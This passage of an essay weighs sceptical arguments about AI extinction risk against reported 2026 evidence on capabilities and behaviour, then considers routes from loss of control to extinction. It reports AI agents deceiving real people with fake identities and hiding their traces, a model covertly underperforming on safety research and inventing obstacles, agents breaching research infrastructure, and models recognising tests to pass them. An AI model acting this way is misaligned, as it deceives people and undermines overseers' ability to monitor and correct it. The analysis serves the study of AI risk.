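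Soares's objection to multi-stage arguments applies here too, since the moderate optimist's 6.25% is simply 1 in 2⁴.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, humanity might survive because many superintelligent systems, most of them misaligned and none under human control, stop one another from taking over. Dung says the method gives an upper bound on the risk because it leaves out any survival story nobody has thought of. Methods like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, so Dung recommends using both.

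Cappelen and colleagues accept the point and are happy to add rival AI systems as a fifth story, though the rivals might fight each other instead of bargaining, with people caught in between. They doubt that unlisted stories would change the total much. A fifth story with a 30% chance of success would lower the moderate optimist's figure only from 6.25% to about 4.4%. The 6.25% is an upper bound only if the probabilities for the other four stories are right, and the risk could be higher if they are too optimistic.

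The best-known sceptics each rely mainly on one or two of these stories. Few rely on a ban, the main hope of those who think the danger is extreme, such as Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Klainerman: proofs are not concepts

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman comes closest to predicting a technical plateau in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He published the essay in October, after a startling few weeks in his field. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, reportedly produced by as many as 10,000 AI agents. On 6 October, it released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with AI followed in November.

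Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct, but he doubts that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people. Training needs a measure of success, and he asks what measure could have led to calculus or general relativity. One of his examples is Évariste Galois's work in algebra. Niels Abel had proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Galois then explained which equations can be solved and why, by studying the symmetries of their solutions, and this transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI could do much of the work of proving theorems and leave people to find ideas like Galois's.

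The results of 2026 disproved the premise that famous open problems are beyond AI. They did not refute Klainerman's claim about concepts, because people had already posed the problems and developed much of the theory. He adds that we learn little about real fluids from the Navier–Stokes solution. But his claim about concepts now places less research beyond AI than it would have a year earlier. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible.

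Klainerman concedes that some AI systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has worked on algorithms used to train the language model it depends on. But people still choose the goals and the tests. Klainerman compares this with attempts to make a living cell from simple chemicals. Seventy years of work have produced many of the cell's parts but no way to make them sustain one another.

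The comparison is not very convincing. AI developers can start from a working process and replace the people in it step by step, whereas biologists have no such process. Self-improvement also does not have to be fully autonomous to be fast. If AI did nine tenths of the work of designing its successor almost instantly, and people did the rest at their usual pace, progress could be up to ten times as fast.

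El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, made the bolder claim that none of what Good predicted in 1965 had happened. He noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose about fivefold. This is poor evidence of a plateau, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as systems approach that limit. AI's mathematical results in 2026 show how much progress was still possible that such a test could not measure. El Louadi's claim that nobody has observed *sustained* self-improvement without human direction is better supported.

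Even if Klainerman is right about concepts, an AI system that only applied existing knowledge, but did so faster and better than people, might be able to break into computer networks or run a military campaign. His claim matters more for scenarios that need new science, such as Soares's machines in the bloodstream. Klainerman lists failures of control among the dangers that deserve attention now. He also thinks the fear of a superintelligence escaping control arises from the ambition to build one. He urges companies to build useful tools instead, but this advice helps only if they follow it.

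### LeCun: intelligence without a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun's main argument is about alignment. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people wrongly assume intelligence comes with a wish to dominate. The two occur together in humans because our ancestors had to survive and compete for status, and they evolved drives that served those ends. AI systems are engineered and have no such history, so they will not want power unless somebody gives them that desire. LeCun also often cites orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating one another.

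This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines will rebel because clever creatures do, but not to Bostrom's convergence argument, which Stuart Russell illustrates with a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't if someone switches it off. LeCun replied to Russell in a public exchange that only incompetent engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that engineers could add new safeguards when the machine misbehaved.

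LeCun's reassurance applies better to the machines he hopes for than to the ones companies sell now. He wants to build systems that plan their actions to satisfy explicit objectives, including safety rules that engineers write in. Today's leading systems get their behavior from training instead, so the problem of hidden goals remains.

LeCun also expects the danger to be manageable because progress will be gradual. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his case from an interview with Lex Fridman, he argues that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures, and that breakthroughs in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If an AI system tries to manipulate you, he expects your own AI assistant to block it like a spam filter. This resembles Dung's story of rival systems that hold each other in check. The defence works only if the assistant is at least as capable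 as the attacker and keeps acting in your interest, and a filter would not help against a biological weapon.

One of LeCun's technical premises has aged badly. He has argued that language models cannot produce long and reliable chains of reasoning, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and errors pile up. If each token has a chance *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

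(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right less than once in 20,000 attempts. Yet AI systems now produce correct long proofs, which a single bad step can ruin. The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so it need not hold for systems that check their work and try again. But a system's ability to prove theorems is not evidence of whether it wants power, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not affect LeCun's main premise.

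### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their argument on slow change and a broad kind of oversight. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, and they expect it to change society over decades. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

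"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products, which is slow. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Adoption also tends to be slower where a mistake could do more harm. A hospital that wanted AI to prescribe drugs would need trials, new rules on liability and staff who knew when to overrule it.

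Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They argue that a very capable system can do great harm only if it gets access to money, machines or weapons, and that people can limit that access. Companies don't have to trust AI completely or approve its every action. They can audit it, monitor it, give it only the permissions a task requires, and install automatic cutoffs like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. A system with judgment poor enough to turn the world into paperclips would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

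That last argument holds up well for incompetent systems. It is weaker for a system that behaves well in small jobs because it knows people are watching, which is the case MIRI worries about. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat deception as an engineering problem and rely on several defences at once. This may work, but only if a capable system cannot defeat them all together. Slow adoption in hospitals also does not protect against a system that acts from its developer's data centre before any customer has used it.

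The results of 2026 weaken the premise that adoption is always slow. AI reached research mathematics quickly, and the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said that OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field. But mathematics is unusually exposed to AI because its products are texts, experts can check them without a laboratory, and a wrong proof does not endanger lives. The upheaval there does not show that factories, courts or armies will change as fast. The pace of adoption remains one of the best reasons to doubt that AI will gradually replace humans, since that would depend on AI taking over these institutions.

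Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in Noema magazine in 2023, expect people to get plenty of warning. Before AI could do without human workers, somebody would have to automate mining, power station construction and cable laying, and people could intervene at each major step. These checkpoints are real, but they help only if people are willing to stop at one, and a company that automates a mine will be thinking about lower costs rather than extinction.

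Richards and colleagues also attack the second-species argument. Their counterexample is the late Devonian period, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction. Many of the victims were surely more intelligent than plants. The example weakens the argument but offers little reassurance about AI, because the plants did their damage without intelligence, hostility or a plan.

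### The charge that extinction talk distracts

Other critics argue that talk of extinction does harm, whether or not the forecast is right. Among the best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that in June 2023, at the digital-rights conference RightsCon, she questioned how much serious attention such worries deserve. She and several colleagues had already argued that harm from AI comes from the people and companies that deploy it, and that stories about all-powerful machines hide their responsibility. In the same month as the conference, an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

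Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service, puts more weight on corporate power. El Louadi quotes her as saying that three or four companies control an unprecedented concentration of computing and economic power while public conversation "is diverted toward science-fiction scenarios". He adds that this benefits the leading firms, which can present themselves as the only ones competent to keep AI safe and so escape antitrust and privacy rules. He also fears that people will tolerate present harms for the sake of preventing an apocalypse.

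Company interests are a reason to check what executives say, but they are weak evidence about the risk itself, because companies have motives both to exaggerate it and to play it down. A firm may want its product to sound powerful, but a firm that fears a ban or a lawsuit would want people to think extinction is a fantasy. Many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics who had no AI company to promote.

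The argument about limited attention is more persuasive. Richards and colleagues point out that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. Measures against different dangers can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but it could also make AI less transparent and strengthen a monopoly. But some measures help with both kinds of danger. For example, keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is sensible whether one fears a superintelligence or a software bug.

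### An experiment on distraction

Part of the charge is easy to test, namely the claim that stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran all three in 2024:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
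- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks of AI, its immediate risks, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

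The table shows the effect of reading about existential risks. The number in brackets is a *p*-value, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
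| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In every group of Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The unadjusted result in Study 3 is compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large distracting effect there is unlikely.

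Hoes and Gilardi therefore provide good evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which frightening headlines immediately crowd out other worries. But their participants saw a few headlines once and answered questions, which does not test what matters most to Whittaker or El Louadi: years of coverage, research budgets and legislators' time. A minister could remain just as worried about biased hiring software but have less time to address it because of a summit on superintelligence.

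### A false alarm and a harmful one

If someone shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre, there may be no fire, or there may be a fire and the shout may start a stampede. We have to look for flames to check for a fire and watch the crowd to check for a stampede, so even a deadly stampede would not show that there was no fire.

Talk of extinction could do harm even if the risk is real, by attracting investors to the companies that create the danger or by leading to badly designed laws. It could also do some good even if the risk is imaginary, for example by persuading companies to test their systems more carefully. El Louadi conflates the truth of the existential-risk thesis with its effects when he argues that it works mainly as a distraction. The thesis might be true even if it does distract, so his case against it has to rest on his evidence about AI.

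Richards and colleagues are more careful. They consider extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely but not impossible, and they say some research on it is worthwhile. They object to making it a *global priority* alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks the risk is higher could still agree with them about priorities if governments could do little useful about it yet, and someone who shares their low estimate could want more work on the risk because so few people are working on it.

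## Whether AI systems are gaining the abilities and motives the argument needs

Klainerman doubts that AI will gain the abilities it would need to threaten humanity, and LeCun doubts that it will gain the motives. MIRI expects it to gain both. Part of this disagreement is testable, and tests in 2026 produced some evidence for each side.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026:

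1. AI systems have sufficient capabilities to undermine human control, such as evading monitors, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down.
2. They have a harmful propensity, meaning a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that lead to loss of control.
3. People deploy them in an enabling environment, which gives them the access and opportunity to do harm.

All three conditions have to hold at once. A system that could break into any network would not escape control if it never tried, and a hostile system would not escape from a computer with no outside connections.

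In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. When models deceived people in laboratory tests, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. For a loss of control to occur, AI systems would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world.

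### Breaking into networks

The judgement about long tasks did not last the year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. In April 2026 a model completed its small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI then spent five months on a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

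| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The older Astra model worked for nearly two days at a stretch in a typical run and still reached its goal. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its networks before.

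The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AI systems may also be worse at avoiding detection than at attacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in every one of the company's network attack simulations but in only 52% of its evasion challenges, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Weak evasion would matter because a system that escaped human control would have to stay hidden or hold out for months.

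Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened".

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models beat that trend too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March one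 model was already at an estimated 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests contained few tasks that long. Researchers can see that the models have improved a great deal, but find it increasingly hard to measure how much.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI's ability to design better AI. If AI systems could do this without people, their other abilities might grow within months instead of years. That would leave less time for the warning shots Carlsmith hopes for, or for the slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

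OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code for running finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had to step in at least once.

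Researchers choose which tasks to hand over to AI and have to check the results, so a 46% success rate does not mean that AI does 46% of the research. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand. It gives them all to agents, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures by hand. With a 46% success rate, the team still works 50 + 54 × 3 = 212 hours instead of 300, so it is about 1.4 times as fast. At 95%, it would be 4.6 times as fast. Even perfect agents would make it only six times as fast unless it also stopped checking the results, which competition would pressure it to do.

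METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the overall effect at another company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the systems that replace them). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

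Whether doubling the pace of research leads to an explosion depends on how much work each new generation of AI takes. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research, and the first took 12 months to develop. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the next takes six months, then three, then six weeks. But if every generation needs twice as much work as the last, each takes 12 months and progress never accelerates. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

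New ideas could be such a bottleneck. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about the ability to invent.

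This result is compatible with OpenAI's figures. An agent can be very useful for running experiments and fixing code, which take up most research hours, but poor at developing new methods, which takes few hours but may matter more. METR found a similar weakness in November. Its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

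Epoch AI's experiment fits Klainerman's claim about concepts better than the year's results in mathematics do. But it tested only two models on one problem, and the AI systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use internally are stronger than the ones they sell. Research could also speed up even if people still supplied the ideas.

### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Evidence about how AI systems tend to behave used to come almost entirely from laboratory scenarios, but in July 2026 AI agents deceived real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents had access to the open internet so they could download tools, and in 10 runs they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

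In the most serious case, which involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

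Two of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one run with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. That is about 21% of the Mythos 5 runs, but the rate is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or told them not to. A mistake in some of the prompts led agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. It also does not know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

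The incident supports part of Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence, because an agent with an ordinary assigned goal used deception to pursue it. The incident does not contradict LeCun's claim that machines will not want power for its own sake, since the agent seems to have been trying only to finish its task. But his claim is less reassuring if machines will deceive people to finish a task.

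In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), by contrast, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks described as safety research than on matched tasks described as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the first group and about 16% in the second, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI ran the test because its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company's monitors mostly missed this behaviour, which became stronger during training, and it did not find the exact cause.

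The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, so it would be a mistake to read it as a machine protecting other AI systems from safety researchers. Some of the tasks did look dubious, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The finding is serious because the model hid its lack of effort. Developers plan to use AI for much of the work of making later systems safe, and they need to know when it is not really trying.

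Anthropic's experiments, however, suggest that training can reduce misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, a task quite unlike giving advice. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits.

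This gives some reason to hope that developers can instil values and not just drill responses. It also bears on MIRI's claim that training produces proxies that fail in new situations, because some lessons carried over to very different ones. However, the experiments used older models, and fictional dilemmas do not test what a much more capable system would do with a real chance to escape control.

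AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that oversight is becoming harder. Developers may therefore miss more of what their systems do.

### What people let the systems reach

Bengio and colleagues judge a deployment environment by how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it may do. An AI company's research network rates highly on all three. Agents there write code, launch experiments and work on the next models, and the company uses them on a large scale. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000.

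Help Net Security reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. The company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it isolated its networks better and expanded its monitoring.

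Narayanan and Kapoor could cite these events in their favour, since people noticed what had happened, cut off access and added defences. AISI likewise stopped its July exercise within an hour of the alarm. But in each case the agents had already acted, and AISI admits it kept allowing open internet access because earlier models had not abused it. Safeguards that are always one generation behind the models may be good enough as long as the damage can be repaired. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

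### From a staged test to a lasting goal

MIRI's argument concerns systems that persistently pursue goals of their own, but tests show only how today's systems behave, usually in artificial situations. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February that there was too little evidence to say whether or how the propensities of present systems would translate into loss of control in future ones. Tests since then have added many examples but have not answered that question.

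Safety tests of GPT-6 Astra have given conflicting results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Later the same month, AISI found that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

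Both findings can be true. A single stable goal, whether good or bad, would probably push Astra in the same direction in such similar tests. The results look more like habits that depend on the situation. This counts somewhat against the idea that the model is secretly scheming, but it is not very reassuring, because nobody can list all the situations in advance. Anthropic similarly found that training on cases like the test need not improve behaviour elsewhere.

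The absence of attacks in testing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A model with a 1% chance of attacking in each test has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tests without attacking, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Applying test results to real use also assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, which is doubtful now that models regularly recognise tests.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has harmful goals, and that a system without them always passes a test for them. If a harmful system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the system is harmful from 20% to about 2%. If a harmful system usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%. Failures can also mislead, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction may do things it would not do to real people.

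A system with stable goals should show them in other ways, by pursuing the same goal in unrelated tasks, keeping to it when its instructions change, and giving up some success at its assigned work for it. Astra's weaker work on safety research comes closest to the last of these, because its instructions gave it no reason to do worse. But an aversion to certain kinds of work falls far short of a plan to take over, which the system would have to maintain across thousands of separate conversations or throughout one very long run.

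### Results that would move each side

It would count against Klainerman's view if, in a version of Epoch AI's experiment, a model that had never seen the human method invented one just as good, and then did the same for other problems. LeCun's position would be hard to defend if systems in ordinary use repeatedly gathered resources or resisted shutdown when their task gave them no reason to. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on several defences at once, so their argument would be weakened if an AI system got past active defenders and kept its access to a network for weeks while the defenders tried to remove it.

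Evidence that should reassure MIRI is harder to identify. If bad behaviour in a test confirms the danger and good behaviour could just be a clever schemer's pretence, no test can count against the theory. MIRI has a principled reason for part of this asymmetry, because a system that cannot yet win a conflict with humans has a motive to behave well until it can. But that reason is weaker for less capable systems, which cannot reliably recognise tests or keep up a pretence. The claim that developers cannot instil the goals they intend would become steadily less plausible if training like Anthropic's kept working in audits by outsiders, in situations the developers had not foreseen, and through several much more capable generations of systems. A reliable way of reading a system's goals from its internal workings would be better still, because it would not depend on the system's good behaviour.

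The case for a sudden takeover would also weaken if research stopped accelerating. The signs would be that companies spent more and more on agents but released new models no faster, and that later models still recovered only a small part of what human inventors achieve.

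## Whether losing control of AI would lead to human extinction

An AI system could escape its developers' control and take over the world's governments but still leave eight billion people alive. People who argue about AI and extinction often say little about what would happen after such a takeover.

### From the first harm to the last survivor

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain of events that could lead from an AI disaster to extinction. Slightly simplified, it has six stages:

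1. AI does serious harm.
2. The harm spreads across countries and industries.
3. People fail to stop it.
4. Civilization collapses.
5. The survivors fail to recover.
6. The last of them die.

Each stage needs its own argument because each has its own obstacles. Malicious code may spread between companies that use the same software but leave others untouched. Engineers may cut it off, as AISI did within an hour in July. If they fail and cities lose power, farmers can still grow food, and people can still raise children even if industry never recovers. Evidence that AI systems can break into networks, however strong, therefore supports only the early stages.

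Real events might not follow this order. A disaster that killed people fast enough would cause extinction before anyone could try to recover.

Governments have the best chance of stopping a loss of control from leading to extinction while the harm is still spreading, but they are not well prepared. The American research institute RAND reports in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that they have no common framework for analysing a loss of control, and that there is no consensus on the best warning signs. However, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which participants rehearsed a response by acting as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommending what the government should do.

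The probability of extinction depends heavily on whether an AI system is trying to cause it. Suppose AI has done serious harm, and each of the five remaining stages has a 20% chance of following from the one before. The chance of extinction is then 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the system also sabotages the response and tries to kill the survivors, the later stages become more likely. Suppose the harm still has a 20% chance of spreading, but each of the four stages after that has an 80% chance. The chance of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%. These numbers are invented, but accidents and deliberate attacks by AI need separate estimates.

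### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", which examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Working with an engineer and a mathematician, he started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

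| Scenario | Could AI use it to cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Engineered pandemic | The team could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless AI went after them |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear | Someone would have to hide an enormous industrial effort |

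Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. He also doubts that AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move as far as the poles.

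The team was less confident about pandemics and could not determine whether they were a likely route to extinction, according to passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The team thought deliberate heating might refute its hypothesis, though it could not see what AI in particular would contribute.

They concluded that an AI system would need all of the following:

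- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as factories or weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI system that met all four requirements, perhaps even unintentionally.

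The study gives good reason to think that present AI systems could not kill everyone. They need people to keep the power on, so they would soon shut down if they succeeded. But the study assumes that people still run the world. A system that had already taken over would control the factories and would not need to hide from anyone. If it had also learned to operate without human workers, the only remaining condition for extinction would be the objective of killing everyone.

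RAND's conclusion about intent also applies only to the scenarios it examined. Vermeer's team studied dangers that people already recognise, and did not examine MIRI's fear that humans would die as a side effect of industry growing beyond what the planet can support.

In a 2025 review of what could make the human species extinct, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies global risks at the University of Cambridge, covered natural disasters, weapons, environmental damage and physics experiments. Like RAND, he thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and he considers extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined. He found more disagreement about engineered diseases. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged the chance of extinction from such diseases to be extremely low, whereas Toby Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century.

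Unlike the RAND study, Ó hÉigeartaigh's review links extinction most directly to a loss of control over a highly capable AI system that is indifferent to human survival. Such a system might transform the Earth's environment for its own purposes, and people would die as a result. The two accounts are compatible because an AI system that had to attack humanity with known weapons would need the goal of killing everyone, while indifference would be enough if the system already controlled the world's industry.

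### Why humans are hard to eliminate

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to leave fewer than 5,000 people. If 5,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 1,400 years. This assumes the survivors could find one another. A few thousand people scattered over six continents in families of four might well die out.

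Humans also live in deserts, on small islands and in the Arctic, and they eat almost anything. A disaster that ruined the harvest in one region might spare the fish in another. Some communities already have little contact with the rest of the world, and others would cut themselves off if they heard that a deadly disease was spreading.

Past epidemics fell far short of extinction. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimate that the diseases European colonists brought killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. This destroyed whole societies, but millions of the survivors' descendants live there today. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he knows of no credible work that shows how a natural pandemic could plausibly be the main cause of human extinction.

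Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of making humans extinct in any year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. This is broadly in line with the typical lifespan of a mammal species, which the palaeontologist Henry Gee puts at about a million years in Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, although he thinks humans may be an exception.

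We cannot learn much about AI from these estimates, because humans have never faced a more capable opponent. Humans have been that opponent for many other species and drove a good number of them extinct, usually without intending to.

### A persistent adversary and a changing planet

Survivors of a one-off disaster can start again once it ends. Suppose humanity consists of 1,000 isolated groups, and a disaster has a 99% chance of destroying any given group. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that it destroys them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

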